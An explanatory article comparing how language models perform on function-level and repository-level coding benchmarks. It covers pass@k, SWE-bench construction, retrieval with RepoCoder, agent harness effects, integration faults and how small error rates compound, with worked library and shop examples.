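# How language models write and review code: single functions compared with whole repositories

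## What do function-level and repository-level tests of code models measure?

Large language models, the kind of AI system behind ChatGPT and Claude, can write computer code from a description in ordinary English. Researchers measure this ability with benchmarks, which are fixed sets of programming tasks with an automatic check for whether each answer is right. In the first widely used code benchmarks, the model had to write short, self-contained functions. In newer ones, it has to change an existing project of thousands of files or build a whole project from nothing.

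### The parts of a software project

A function is a named piece of code that takes inputs and returns a result. In a small program for a lending library, the function `days_late` takes a due date and a second date and returns the number of days between them, as a negative number if the book is not yet due. It is in a file called `dates.py`. A second file, `fees.py`, contains `late_fee`, which calls `days_late` and charges ten pence a day. A third, `reminders.py`, also calls `days_late` and treats a negative result as the number of days the borrower has left. A fourth, `loans.py`, records who has which book. These files, together with their tests and build settings, make up the repository.

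A unit test is a short piece of code that runs a function on a chosen input and checks the result, for example that the fine for a book three days late is 30 pence. The build turns the files into something that runs, by fetching outside libraries and, in many languages, compiling the code. Developers change a repository by writing a patch, which is a set of edits. The diff shows the lines that the patch adds and removes. Developers submit the patch in a pull request, and the project's maintainers review it and decide whether to merge it.

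Both `late_fee` and the reminders have a cross-file dependency, meaning they rely on the behaviour of code in another file. Integration means making separately written parts build and run together correctly. If one programmer writes `days_late` to count in hours and another writes `late_fee` to expect days, each function can pass its own tests while every bill is wrong. A global invariant is a condition that must hold across the whole program, such as "no book is on loan to two people at once". No single function can guarantee this, because even if the checkout function enforces it, a renewal function in another file can break it.

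### HumanEval, MBPP and pass@k

The two classic function-level benchmarks date from 2021. *Evaluating Large Language Models Trained on Code* (Chen, Tworek and colleagues, 2021) introduced HumanEval, a set of 164 Python problems. Each problem gives the model a function's first line (its name and inputs) and a short description, often with an example or two, and the model writes the body. The body counts as correct if it passes the problem's unit tests, which average 7.7 per problem. The team wrote the problems by hand because their model had trained on a large share of GitHub, the main site for sharing code, which already contained solutions to many published problems.

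MBPP, short for Mostly Basic Programming Problems, is larger and plainer. Crowdworkers with basic Python knowledge wrote its 974 tasks, each with a short problem statement, a self-contained solution and three tests (Austin, Odena and colleagues, 2021, *Program Synthesis with Large Language Models*). The solutions average 6.8 lines. The prompt includes the three tests, so a model could in principle write code that works only for those cases. Austin and colleagues checked for this with extra tests and found that solutions failed them only occasionally.

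Models produce different code each time they try, so a score has to specify how many tries it allows. Pass@k is the estimated chance that at least one of k generated solutions passes all tests. To compute it, Chen and colleagues generated n solutions per problem, counted the c that passed, and averaged this quantity over the problems:

pass@k = 1 − C(n−c, k) / C(n, k)

C(n, k) is the number of ways to choose k items from n, so the fraction is the chance that k solutions picked at random from the n all fail. Suppose a model writes 10 solutions and 3 pass. For k = 1, the fraction is 7/10 and pass@1 is 0.30. For k = 5, it is 21/252 and pass@5 is about 0.92. The shortcut 1 − (1 − 0.3)^5 gives 0.83, and it underestimates pass@k on average. Drawing only k solutions per problem would avoid the formula but give a noisy estimate, so Chen and colleagues drew 200.

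The meaning of a score depends a good deal on k. Codex, the OpenAI model in that paper, solved 28.8% of HumanEval problems with one try and 70.2% with a hundred. But reaching the second score in practice requires already having the tests and using them to pick out a correct solution. A further-trained version of Codex produced at least one correct solution in a hundred tries on 77.5% of problems, but only 44.5% were solved when the solution was chosen by the highest average probability the model gave it.

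HumanEval is now mostly of historical interest because its scores barely distinguish good models from one another. Success rates have risen from single digits to over 95%, according to the survey *From Code Foundation Models to Agents and Applications* (2025).

### A ladder of scope

Most programming also doesn't consist of writing isolated functions. Li, Li and colleagues (2024), in *DevEval*, analysed over a million functions from 500 Python projects and found that 73.8% of them use other code defined in the project. Those functions average 3.22 such dependencies, about 30% of which are in another file. The average project had 238 files and about 46,000 lines. Yu, Shen and colleagues (2023), in *CoderEval*, found much the same in popular Java and Python projects. They sorted functions into six levels by the most distant code each function needs: only the language's built-ins, the standard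 library, a public outside library, the same class, the same file, or another file in the project. HumanEval covers the first two levels.

Newer benchmarks include larger tasks. *PolyCodeEval* (Yang, Jiang and colleagues, 2026) takes tasks of several sizes from the same 58 open-source repositories in five programming languages. *SWE-bench* (Jimenez, Yang and colleagues, 2023) takes its tasks from issues, the bug reports and feature requests that users file against a project. The largest tasks are in *Zero2Repo* (Yang, Shi and colleagues, 2026), where the model starts in an empty folder.

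| Step | What the model writes | What the model sees | What the tests check |
|---|---|---|---|
| Isolated function (HumanEval, MBPP) | One function, about 7 lines | A description, with the function's first line or sample tests | The function on its own |
| Function in a repository (PolyCodeEval) | One function, 29 lines on average | Its first line and a description; some methods add code from the repository | The function in its place: the repository must build and pass the tests that involve it |
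| Whole file (PolyCodeEval) | One file, about 900 lines on average | An outline of the file and a description of each function; agents can also read the other files | The file in its place, in the same way |
| Issue fix (SWE-bench) | A patch, 33 lines across 1.7 files on average | The issue and the repository as it stood before the fix | That the problem is gone and that related behaviour still works |
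| Complete repository (PolyCodeEval, Zero2Repo) | Everything, about 2,500 lines on average in PolyCodeEval | Written requirements, sometimes with a skeleton of files and interfaces | The finished program, from outside, through its public interface |

PolyCodeEval's strictest measure is the full-pass rate, the share of all tasks whose code builds and passes every associated test. Zero2Repo is just as strict, scoring a repository zero if it fails even one test. The model never sees the tests while it works, and it must also supply the packaging and build files that tasks at every lower level provide.

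An issue fix ranks above a whole file, though it is usually far shorter, because the model has to find the right place among thousands of files and keep the change compatible with the code that depends on it.

Researchers define "repository-level" differently. In *Do Not Treat Code as Natural Language* (2026), "repository-level code generation" means writing one function with the rest of the repository available, which is how most such benchmarks work, according to the paper. *CrossCodeEval* (2023) uses even smaller tasks, code completions that an automatic analysis selected because they need something from another file. *RepoZero* (2026) separates single-file from repository-level coding. *Doc2Harness* (2026) groups HumanEval and SWE-bench together as local edits to existing code and puts building repositories from scratch in a separate class. Here, a task of any length is repository-level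 if the correctness of its solution depends on the rest of a repository.

### How SWE-bench turns a real fix into a task

Suppose a user of the library program files an issue: "I returned a book two days early and got 20 pence credit." A developer opens a pull request that makes `days_late` return zero instead of a negative number and adds a test that returning a book early costs nothing. The maintainers merge it.

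Jimenez and colleagues collected about 90,000 pull requests from 12 popular Python repositories. They kept the 11,407 that maintainers had merged, that resolved an issue, and that changed the project's test files. They then split each one into a test patch, which contains the edits to test files, and a gold patch, which contains the remaining edits and is the developers' own solution.

Next, they restored the repository to its state before the fix, applied the test patch, ran the tests, and recorded which passed. Then they applied the gold patch and ran the same tests again. In the library example, the new test fails the first time and passes the second, which makes it a fail-to-pass test. The older test, which checks that being three days late costs 30 pence, passes both times, which makes it a pass-to-pass test. The team kept only tasks with at least one fail-to-pass test. They also removed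 tasks that would not install, and tasks whose tests call a function by a name that the developer invented in the fix, since nobody could guess it. This left 2,294 tasks.

The model is given the issue and the old repository, but not the developers' patch or the test patch. It writes its own patch, which can differ completely from the developers' version. The grader applies the test patch and the model's patch, and counts the issue as resolved only if every fail-to-pass and pass-to-pass test succeeds. The resolve rate is the share of issues resolved, which is the same as pass@1 if the model gets one try.

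In 2023 the best model, Claude 2, resolved 1.96% of SWE-bench tasks. In 2024 OpenAI released a subset of 500 tasks that human annotators had checked (*Introducing SWE-bench Verified*, 2024). Leading models now resolve about 96% of that subset, based on the scores in *From Repositories to Training Environments* (2026). However, OpenAI no longer recommends it because models may have seen the tasks in training, a problem called contamination (*Why SWE-bench Verified no longer measures frontier coding capabilities*, 2026).

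### Three differences that comparisons mix up

When a model does worse on repository-level tests than on function-level tests, the tests may differ in at least three ways: how much code the model writes, how much of the surrounding code it can see, and whether it answers in a single response or works as an agent.

A task in a huge repository can require very little code. Deng, Da and colleagues (2025), in *SWE-Bench Pro*, report that 161 of the 500 SWE-bench Verified tasks need only one or two changed lines. SWE-Bench Pro leaves out small edits, and its reference solutions average 107.4 lines across 4.1 files. Brand and Denain (2025), in *What skills does SWE-bench Verified evaluate?*, note that annotators estimated an experienced engineer would need less than an hour for about 90% of the Verified tasks. A high score on SWE-bench Verified is therefore good evidence that a model can find and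 make small fixes in a large Python project, but weaker evidence that it can make large changes.

A model's score also depends on which code it is shown, and showing it more can lower the score. Jimenez and colleagues tested Claude 2 on the same task with different selections of code. When it received files chosen by keyword search, it resolved 1.96% of issues with a limit of 13,000 tokens (chunks of text, usually shorter than a word) and 1.22% with a limit of 50,000, even though the longer input included more of the files that needed editing. Giving it only the files that the developers had edited raised the rate to 4.8%, and cutting those files down to the lines around the real edit raised it to 5.9%. "The model had access to the repository" can therefore describe several different setups. Claude 2 is a 2023 model, and newer models may cope much better with long inputs.

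The third difference was the largest in these early experiments. A coding agent is a model that can search files, edit them and run commands over many steps, reading the result of each step before choosing the next. *SWE-agent* (Yang, Jimenez and colleagues, 2024) let models search a repository, view a file 100 lines at a time, edit it and run the code, and automatically rejected edits containing syntax errors. On the full SWE-bench, GPT-4 Turbo resolved 12.47% of issues as an agent, compared with 1.31% in a single attempt from retrieved files. The agent also chose its own context, so this comparison doesn't isolate the effect of working in steps.

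The harness, meaning the software that supplies a model's tools, context and limits, affects scores separately from the model. GPT-4 Turbo resolved 18% of a 300-task subset with the special commands and 11% with an ordinary command line. Scores also rose significantly when the research group Epoch AI upgraded its harness, test environments and token limits in February 2026, according to its *SWE-bench Verified* page. A score is therefore hard to interpret without knowing the harness and date.

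Even PolyCodeEval, which uses the same repositories for its function-level and repository-level tests, uses different methods at each level. Its best full-pass rates are 71.7% for functions, using one-shot prompting and retrieval methods, and 31.0% for complete repositories, which agents built.

### Writing code and reviewing it

All of these benchmarks test how well a model writes code, which they grade by running it. When a model reviews code, it receives someone else's change, usually as a diff, and has to say whether it is right and what is wrong with it. Running the tests is not enough to determine this. METR (2026), an independent group that evaluates AI systems, asked four maintainers to review patches that had passed SWE-bench's automatic grader, and they would not have merged many of them.

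The library fix shows how scope affects review. The diff changes a line or two in `dates.py` and adds a sensible test. It stops the credits but breaks `reminders.py`, which needs those negative numbers to work out how many days a borrower has left. Nothing in the diff mentions reminders, so a reviewer has to look for other code that calls `days_late` to find the fault. SWE-bench's method would probably miss the fault, because it runs only the test files that the developers' pull request edited.

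People who use AI to check AI-written code often rely on it for code they won't read themselves. If the checker has done well only on single functions, those results are no evidence that it would catch the broken reminders, and a larger codebase has more places where such a fault can occur.

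## How much accuracy is lost when code must fit a repository?

In 2024, models that solved about 90% of HumanEval problems solved fewer than a third of the functions taken from large real projects. Newer models do much better, but how much accuracy they still lose depends on how it is measured. In the most careful recent comparison, code at every scale passes roughly nine tests in ten, so almost nothing is lost by that measure. If code must pass every test to count as correct, the best score falls from 72% for functions to 31% for complete repositories.

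### Early results

ClassEval (2023) tests whether models can write a whole class rather than a single function. A class groups data with the functions that work on it, called methods. The benchmark has 100 Python classes, such as a banking system or a book database, with 412 methods that often rely on one another, according to *Evaluation of the Programming Skills of Large Language Models* (2024). Each class comes with about 33 tests, which can score the methods separately or the class as a whole, as *Evaluating Software Process Models for Multi-Agent Class-Level Code Generation* (2025) explains. A model can therefore get most methods right and still fail the class. Because the classes stand alone, ClassEval can't measure how well models write code that depends on other files.

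*On the Impacts of Contexts on Repository-Level Code Generation* (Le Hai, Nguyen and Bui, 2024) uses the RepoExec benchmark to test models on 355 Python functions from real projects. Each prompt includes all the project code that the original function calls directly. DeepSeek-R1, added in a later revision of the paper, did best, solving 42.6% on the first try, while GPT-4o solved 37% to 38%. Most attempts therefore failed even though the prompts contained the necessary project code. Some models also rewrote helper functions they had been given. Such code can pass its tests, but it leaves the project with two versions of the same helper to maintain. Error messages helped some models substantially. GPT-3.5 rose from 27% to 42% after three rounds of seeing its errors and trying again. However, only 22.8% of the functions involve another file, so RepoExec mostly tests whether models can use code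 from the same file.

RepoCod, introduced in *Can Language Models Replace Programmers for Coding?* (Liang, Jiang and colleagues, 2024), is a harder test of cross-file dependencies. It contains 980 functions from 11 popular Python projects, which average 2,610 files each, and 50.8% of the functions call code in other files. The team tested ten models, including GPT-4o, Claude 3.5 Sonnet, DeepSeek-V2.5 and several versions of CodeLlama and DeepSeek-Coder. GPT-4o did best, solving 11.3% of the functions from their first line and description alone, and 27.4% when it also received functions that a keyword search had found in the project. With a search by meaning instead, it solved 27.0% overall: 44.6% of the functions that use no other project code, 36.7% of those that use only code in the same file, and 12.9% of those that use other files. Its best result on that last group was 18.7%, with the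 keyword search.

Part of this drop comes from length and complexity rather than dependencies. Functions that use other files are nearly twice as long as self-contained ones (441 tokens against 234) and have more branches. But functions whose only dependencies are in their own file are shorter and simpler than self-contained ones, and GPT-4o's success rate on them was still eight points lower. This suggests that dependencies themselves make functions harder to write, though the evidence is weak because the gap is small and there are only 177 such functions.

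*MRG-Bench* (Li, Gao and Zhang, 2025) measured how much the surrounding code helps, using 383 functions in Python, Java and Go, described only by the developers' own comments. Claude 3.5 Sonnet solved 8.6% from the comment and the function's first line, and 32.5% when it could also see the rest of the file. No model reached 40% on average, including the reasoning models o3-mini and DeepSeek-R1. Five models then classified Claude's failures by majority vote. In over 68% of cases, they judged that Claude had misunderstood what the function was supposed to do, rather than how to do it. This is plausible given how short the comments are (38 tokens on average in Go). In the library program, the comment "work out the charge for a loan" leaves out that the charge is ten pence a day and applies only to late books, which the rest of the file might show.

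*DependEval* (Du, Liu and colleagues, 2025) tested over 25 models on whether they understand how files depend on each other. The best, DeepSeek-V3, averaged about 70 out of 100 at putting files in order of dependency, 52 at working out a project's structure from a description, and 42 at adding a feature across several files. A language model graded the edits by comparing them with a reference answer, and nobody ran the code, so the 42 is weaker evidence than a score from tests. The three scores are also not on the same scale.

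### PolyCodeEval: four sizes of task from the same projects

These studies used different projects, descriptions and tests, so we can't learn much about the effect of scope by comparing their scores. PolyCodeEval, from October 2026, removes one of these differences by using the same 58 Python, JavaScript, Java, Go and C++ repositories throughout. Yang and colleagues drew 2,324 functions and 150 files from them for models to write. Models also build all 58 complete repositories, both from written requirements alone and from requirements plus a skeleton of the original project. The skeleton has the folders, public interfaces and build settings but none of the working code.

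For functions and files, the team deleted the original code, asked a model to replace it, and put the new code into the otherwise unchanged repository. Claude Sonnet 4.6 wrote the task descriptions from the original code. It also added tests where the existing ones were thin, bringing the share of the code's lines that the tests run to 93.9% on average. The original code passes every task's tests.

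Besides the full-pass rate, PolyCodeEval has two looser measures. The build rate is the share of all tasks whose code builds. The test-pass rate is the average share of tests passed, counting only tasks whose code builds.

| Task | Setup | Build rate | Test-pass rate | Full-pass rate |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Function | GPT-5.4 alone | 63.5% | 91.0% | 48.8% |
| Function | Sonnet 4.6 alone | 54.7% | 89.6% | 40.4% |
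| Function | GPT-5.4 with retrieval (RepoCoder) | 85.4% | 92.5% | 71.7% |
| File | GPT-5.4 alone | 70.7% | 97.4% | 55.3% |
| File | Sonnet 4.6 alone | 73.3% | 97.3% | 57.3% |
| File | GPT-5.4 as an agent (Codex) | 88.0% | 97.1% | 76.7% |
| File | Sonnet 4.6 as an agent (Claude Code) | 74.0% | 93.0% | 56.7% |
| Repository from scratch | GPT-5.4 as an agent (Codex) | 63.8% | 88.5% | 20.7% |
| Repository from scratch | Sonnet 4.6 as an agent (Claude Code) | 74.1% | 91.0% | 22.4% |
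| Repository with skeleton | GPT-5.4 as an agent (Codex) | 60.3% | 89.3% | 29.3% |
| Repository with skeleton | Sonnet 4.6 as an agent (Claude Code) | 62.1% | 92.2% | 31.0% |

Codex and Claude Code are the coding agents of OpenAI and Anthropic. This Codex shares only its name with the 2021 model introduced alongside HumanEval. The team also tried ChatDev, a system in which several copies of a model divide up the design, coding and testing. It did worse than the ordinary agents, and at most 17.2% of the repositories it wrote from scratch passed in full.

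### Why few repositories pass every test

Claude Code successfully built 43 of the 58 repositories from scratch, and these passed 91% of their tests on average. Only 13 passed every test, so the other 30 must have averaged about 87%.

A faulty function usually fails badly, unlike a faulty repository, which usually fails on a few details. Of the functions that GPT-5.4 wrote with retrieval and that built successfully, 84% passed every test. By the same calculation, the rest passed only about half of their tests.

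Yang and colleagues found that functions and files that build usually do their main job, but sometimes mishandle a boundary case, an error condition or a project-specific rule. They attribute the low full-pass rate for complete repositories to integration, because build settings, dependencies and interfaces have to agree across the whole program. A 2,500-line program has many more places for either kind of error than a 29-line function, and small chances of error in each part add up to a large chance of at least one.

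Repositories are also graded more strictly, because a repository has to pass its whole test suite, while a function has to pass only the tests that involve it. Code of the same quality is less likely to pass every test when there are more of them. Some of the fall from 72% to 31% or 22% therefore comes from the stricter grading, and PolyCodeEval's figures don't show how much.

The build failures are a more straightforward loss. A quarter to two fifths of the complete repositories never ran, which can happen when a program imports something that doesn't exist or leaves out an outside library it needs. The results for Python look different, probably because Python code doesn't have to be compiled and many mistakes appear only when it runs. Claude Code got 12 of 13 Python repositories to build from scratch, but only one passed every test.

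The skeleton had mixed effects. With it, Claude Code produced 18 fully correct repositories, up from 13, but the number that built fell from 43 to 36. In Java, that number fell from 9 out of 11 to 3. Yang and colleagues say this is because the skeleton shows the agent which parts the program needs, but also forces it to match interfaces and a folder structure it didn't choose. An agent working from scratch only has to keep its own code consistent. With so few repositories, though, the gain of five could partly be chance.

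### Are larger tasks harder in themselves?

The best score for files (76.7%) is higher than the best score for functions (71.7%), although a file is about 30 times as long. Nobody tested an agent on the functions, so these scores don't show that files are easier for agents. The function-level methods all wrote code without being able to run it or explore the repository.

A fairer comparison uses the models alone, with one response per task. Both models still score higher on files than on functions, with 55.3% against 48.8% for GPT-5.4 and 57.3% against 40.4% for Sonnet 4.6. The mix of languages differs between the two sets, which could explain some of this. Another possible reason is that the model gets more information for a file. It sees an outline of the whole file and a description of every function in it, while for a single function it sees only that function's description and first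 line.

Yang and colleagues tested whether this information matters by comparing two versions of each of the 1,891 functions that appear in both sets. The model wrote one version as a standalone function and the other as part of an entire file. The team then cut the function out of that file, put it into the original repository and ran the same tests. GPT-5.4's full-pass rate was 50.1% for functions written alone and 55.0% for those taken from whole files. Sonnet 4.6's rates were 40.2% and 51.6%. Both differences are far larger than chance would produce.

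This is the best evidence in PolyCodeEval that related code helps, because the functions, tests and models are the same and no agent is involved. However, the model wrote some of the related code itself in the same response, so the experiment changed how much it wrote as well as what it saw. Still, if writing more code were harmful in itself, the scores should have fallen. For tasks up to the size of a file, missing information about the surrounding code seems to reduce accuracy more than length does.

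PolyCodeEval probably understates how much accuracy models lose in everyday use when their code must fit a repository. A model that had read the correct solution wrote the descriptions, and three models then checked them for completeness. Developers' own comments are much vaguer, as the MRG-Bench results suggest, and a model needs the surrounding code more when the request is vague.

### How retrieval finds related code

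Retrieval means searching the repository for useful code and adding it to the prompt. *RepoCoder* (Zhang, Chen and colleagues, 2023), which describes the method behind the 71.7% score, uses one of the simplest methods. It searches in two rounds, and the model's first attempt helps find code for its second.

1. The program cuts every file into overlapping windows of lines. For writing functions, each window has 50 lines and starts 10 lines below the previous one.
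2. It takes the last 50 lines before the gap that the model has to fill, and looks for the windows most similar to them.
3. It puts up to ten of these windows into the prompt, with their file names, and the model writes a draft.
4. It searches again, this time using the last 40 lines before the gap and the first 10 lines of the draft.
5. The model writes the function again with the new windows in its prompt. The cycle can continue, with each draft guiding the next search.

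The standard version measures similarity by dividing the number of distinct tokens that appear in both pieces of code by the number that appear in either. If the query has 30 distinct tokens, a window has 25, and 15 appear in both, the similarity is 15/(30 + 25 − 15), or 0.375. The search doesn't use the code's meaning and requires no extra training.

Suppose the model has to write `late_fee` in the library program. The lines before the gap are about money, so the first search may return other code about money. The model guesses that it needs the number of days between two dates and writes a call to `days_between`, which doesn't exist. This draft still contains words such as "days", "due" and "date", so the second search is more likely to find `days_late` in `dates.py`, and the model can correct the call. Zhang and colleagues show a real case in which a draft had plausible but wrong parameters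 and the second search found the right ones.

Most of the improvement comes from the first search. In one 2023 test, GPT-3.5 Turbo reproduced the developers' code exactly in 40.6% of cases when it saw only the current file, 55.3% after one search of the repository, and 56.8% after a second search that used its first draft as the query. Searching with the correct answer instead reached only 57.8%, so a better draft could hardly have helped.

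In PolyCodeEval, RepoCoder raised GPT-5.4's full-pass rate on functions from 48.8% to 71.7%, mostly because more of the code built successfully. The rate nearly doubled in Java, from 33.3% to 65.4%, but barely changed in Python, going from 42.5% to 42.1%. RepoCoder beat two methods from 2025 that choose context in more elaborate ways, HCP (68.9%) and AlignCoder (50.3%), but it used about ten times as many tokens as GPT-5.4 alone.

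Searching by similarity can miss code that a function needs, because that code may not look like the function. *Do Not Treat Code as Natural Language* found that these searches missed 40% to 60% of the project code that the correct solution uses. Cutting files into fixed windows also causes problems, because a window can end in the middle of a class. In one of the paper's examples, the search returned part of a class for handling files but not its `exists` method. The model invented a method called `isfile`, and the program crashed.

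The same paper trained a search tool to predict which functions, classes and variables the new code would need. The tool found about 90% of them, but the accuracy of a small model (Qwen2.5-Coder 7B) on RepoExec rose only from 20.8% to 22.0%, and to 23.3% when the prompt also included similar code. Liang and colleagues gave GPT-4o the exact functions that the solution calls, along with a little of the preceding code, and it solved 12.2% of RepoCod's cross-file functions. It solved 16.3% when they supplied the rest of the file instead. Telling a model which parts exist is evidently not enough. It also benefits from context that shows how the project uses them and what the neighbouring code is for.

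Giving a model the file that contains the function sometimes works better than searching the repository for context. Li and colleagues tested the older DeepSeek-Coder-33B model on MRG-Bench. It solved 22.2% of the functions when given that file without any search, and 18.1% with RepoCoder, which searches the repository.

### Why Claude Code gained nothing from the repository

An agent can search the repository itself, so it should be able to avoid many of these problems. Codex with GPT-5.4 completed 76.7% of PolyCodeEval's files correctly, 21 points more than GPT-5.4 alone. Claude Code with Sonnet 4.6 had the same kind of access to the repository but completed 56.7%, slightly less than the 57.3% that Sonnet completed alone.

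To find out why, Yang and colleagues examined a sample of the failures. The largest problem they report is that 20 of the 150 runs produced nothing to test. Some crashed, and others ran past the ten-minute limit while the agent was still reading or repeatedly editing. In other runs, Claude Code stopped normally but left some functions unwritten. In some, it drew the wrong conclusions from other files it had read. It mixed up parameter types, called methods that didn't exist, or misread the structure of the data a function returned.

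Of the 130 Claude Code runs that left something to test, 85 (65%) produced a correct file, which would be a gain of about eight points over Sonnet alone. That figure is too high, because the runs that failed to finish were probably on harder files. It still suggests that repository access helped in many cases, and that time limits and unfinished work cancelled out the benefit.

Claude Code did better than Sonnet alone in Java, Go and JavaScript, and worse in C++ and Python. In Python its full-pass rate halved, but only from four of 13 files to two.

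The result therefore applies to one model in one harness with a ten-minute limit. It doesn't show that Sonnet 4.6 can't use a repository, let alone that agents in general can't. It does show that access alone doesn't guarantee success, because the agent still has to find the right code, interpret it correctly, and finish.

### What newer models change

GPT-5.4 and Claude Sonnet 4.6 are well behind the best models of December 2026. The clearest sign of progress on complete repositories comes from Zero2Repo, a benchmark by Yang and colleagues that is as strict as PolyCodeEval but was made by a different team. GPT-6 Astra solved 15 of the benchmark's 17 tasks in Codex, and Claude Opus 5.5 solved 14 in the OpenCode harness.

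These scores can't be compared directly with PolyCodeEval's 22.4%. The Zero2Repo agents received a detailed contract that fixed the name and behaviour of every public function, and they had two hours for each task. The first 11 tasks come from well-known projects that the models had very likely seen in training. The results also changed a lot when the team swapped harnesses, with GPT-6 Astra solving 12 tasks and Claude Opus 5.5 solving 11. Each agent had only one run per task, so either the harness or luck could explain the change.

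Across all 18 combinations of model and harness, 121 failed attempts had complete test results, and 95 of those passed at least 90% of the tests. GPT-6 Astra's two failures in Codex both passed at least 96%. Another 51 attempts had no complete result, for example because the agent ran out of time or never submitted its work.

Newer models have clearly raised the share of repositories that are right in every detail. It is harder to say whether they have also narrowed the gap between functions and repositories, because the PolyCodeEval study didn't include these models and Zero2Repo has no function-level tasks for comparison.

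## Why do correct parts fail when they are combined?

Suppose an online shop keeps its prices in a database. Reading the database is slow, so the program also keeps copies of recent prices in a cache, a small store that is quick to read. The function `set_price` writes a new price to the database. The function `get_price` returns the cached copy if there is one, and otherwise reads the database and saves a copy in the cache. A customer looks at a mug that costs 10 pounds, so the cache now contains 10. The owner then raises the price to 12. `set_price` correctly writes 12 to the database, but no code clears the old price from the cache, so `get_price` correctly returns the cached copy and the next customer sees 10.

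Both functions pass their unit tests. One test sets a price to 12 and checks that the database contains 12. The other puts 10 in the cache and checks that `get_price` returns 10. To catch the fault, a test has to read the price, change it to 12, and read it again. Without the first read, the cache would be empty and the test would pass despite the fault.

The programmers could also write down the invariant that any cached price for an item equals its price in the database. `set_price` breaks this invariant because it lacks a line that deletes or replaces the cached copy. Every other function that writes prices, such as one that applies a January sale to the whole shop, needs the same line. The invariant applies to all of these functions, including ones nobody has written yet, whereas a test covers only the functions it runs.

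### Six causes

The cached price is a fault of shared state. The other common causes are just as hard to see from inside one function.

| Cause | Example | A check that would reveal it |
|---|---|---|
| Mismatched interface | One function returns a fee in pence, and the function that prints the bill expects pounds | Print the bill for a known fee |
| Unstated assumption | A search function works only on sorted lists, but its caller passes a list in order of purchase | Search a list that comes from the real caller |
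| Shared state | One function changes a price while another reads an old copy | Read, change, and read again |
| Order of operations | A library program sends overdue reminders before it records the day's returns | Return an overdue book, then run the whole evening job |
| Duplicated logic changed in one place | The shop raises its delivery charge in the checkout code but not in the refund code | Buy an item, cancel the order, and check that the refund matches the payment |
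| Property of the whole program | Showing a product takes one database query, so a page of 5,000 products takes 5,000 | Time the page with a realistic amount of data |

Some mismatched interfaces are easy to notice because the program won't build, a common problem for PolyCodeEval's complete repositories. But if one function returns a price in pence and another expects pounds, the program still builds and runs because both values are numbers.

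Unit tests can miss faults in the order of operations. *LLM-based Low-Level Integration Test Generation for Java* (2026) gives the example of a component that writes XML, a text format for data. The program must set each element's name before it starts writing that element, or it crashes. Unit tests often replace neighbouring components with mocks, which are stand-ins that return prepared answers. A mock may accept calls in any order, so the test passes without exercising the real interaction.

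A fault can also go unnoticed in a running system. *Compound AI System Reliability* (2026) describes an incident in a company's document search, which converted documents and queries into lists of numbers and looked for close matches. A scheduled job began converting documents with a new model, but the search still converted queries with the old one. The average similarity score fell from 0.78 to 0.41. The search still returned results, and a language model wrote fluent answers from irrelevant documents for nine days before a user complained.

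Security, like speed, often depends on the whole program. A password check in one function doesn't protect data that users can also reach through code without the check.

### How small error rates add up

Suppose a program has 50 parts and 100 connections between them, and each of these 150 items has a 0.99 probability of being right. If the errors are independent, the probability that the whole program is right is 0.99^150, or about 0.22. If testing and repair remove 90% of the errors, each item is wrong with probability 0.001, and the probability that the whole program is right rises to 0.999^150, or about 0.86.

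The benefit of testing depends on which faults the tests catch. Unit tests mostly check parts. If they remove 90% of the faults in the parts but none in the connections, the probability that the program has no faults is 0.999^50 × 0.99^100, or about 0.35. Removing 90% of the faults in the connections and none in the parts would raise it to about 0.55, because this program has twice as many connections as parts.

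Sinha, Arun and colleagues (2025), in *The Illusion of Diminishing Returns*, use the same kind of model to calculate how many steps a task can have before the chance of a perfect result falls to a chosen level s. If each step is right with probability p, the number of steps is ln(s)/ln(p). For an even chance of success, that is about 69 steps when p is 0.99 and 693 when p is 0.999. A small improvement on a test of single functions could therefore allow a program ten times as large. The formula assumes that accuracy stays constant, that errors are independent, and that the model never corrects itself.

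Real errors are often correlated, which can raise or lower the chance that the whole program is correct. Suppose the only source of error is a requirement that the model misreads 1% of the time, and that misreading it makes every item wrong. Each item is still correct with probability 0.99, and so is the whole program. Most real programs probably lie between this case and full independence, so the independent estimate of 0.22 is likely too low for that error rate.

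However, checking is less effective when errors in the code and its tests are correlated. A model that misunderstood a requirement when it wrote the code may repeat the mistake in the test, which will then pass. If testing catches only half of the faults instead of 90%, the 0.86 falls to 0.47.

Two studies measured shared errors by comparing several programs written for the same task. *A Systematic Methodology for Evaluating Failure Independence in LLM-Generated Code* (Nogueira, Pattabiraman and colleagues, 2026) tested 12 models on 224 short problems. Taking a majority vote among five programs raised the share of problems solved completely from 88% to 91%. This was 44% of the gain that independent errors would have allowed, and it fell below 30% of that gain when all the programs came from the same model.

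In *N-Version Programming with Coding Agents*, Ron, Baudry and Monperrus (2026) had agents write versions of a missile-defence program from one specification, then ran the 48 that passed an initial screening on a million random inputs. At least two versions failed together on 429 inputs, compared with about 115 expected by chance. Many versions computed the circle that passes through three points when they needed the smallest circle that contains them. Voting in groups of three still cut the average number of failures from 387 for a single version to 131. The versions were alternatives to one another, so the results don't show how errors correlate between the parts of one program. They suggest that a second model is a useful check, but much less useful than a truly independent one.

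An agent can also raise the probability of a correct program by testing and repairing its code more than once. If a second round of testing catches 90% of the faults that the first round missed, the probability rises from 0.86 to about 0.985. The second round needs different tests, because repeating the same ones finds nothing new, and the calculation assumes that the repairs don't introduce new faults.

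A model's earlier mistakes can make its later work less accurate. Sinha and colleagues asked models to keep a running total of numbers looked up in a list, and inserted wrong totals earlier in the conversation. The more errors they inserted, the less accurate the later answers became. If a similar effect raised the error rate in the 150-item program from 1% to 2% after the first 50 items, the chance of a correct program would fall from 0.22 to 0.08. Models that reason at length before answering were not affected by earlier mistakes in this task. Programming is harder than addition in one respect, because a faulty helper function breaks the code that calls it, however carefully the model writes that code.

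### What a contract between functions must state

A contract sets out what a function needs from its callers and what it guarantees in return. In Dafny, a programming language with a built-in verifier, programmers write contracts as part of the code and the verifier tries to prove that the code satisfies them for every allowed input. A contract can have five kinds of clause:

- `requires` gives the precondition, which must hold when another function makes the call. For a search function, it might be that the list is sorted.
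- `ensures` gives the postcondition, which must hold when the function finishes.
- `reads` lists the memory that the function may look at.
- `modifies` lists the memory that it may change.
- `decreases` names a quantity that shrinks with each repetition, which proves that the function eventually stops.

A caller needs the `reads` and `modifies` clauses to know what a call leaves unchanged. Without them, the verifier can't prove that a function for printing a receipt doesn't also change the price.

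Dafny checks each method (its name for an ordinary executable function) separately. When one method calls another, the verifier first has to prove the precondition of the method being called. It may then rely on that method's postcondition, but on nothing else that its code happens to do. Suppose one method turns x into y and a second turns y into z. Besides a proof that each method satisfies its own contract, the verifier needs three facts:

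1. Every input that the program allows satisfies the first method's precondition.
2. The first method's postcondition implies the second method's precondition.
3. The two postconditions together imply the result that the program is meant to guarantee.

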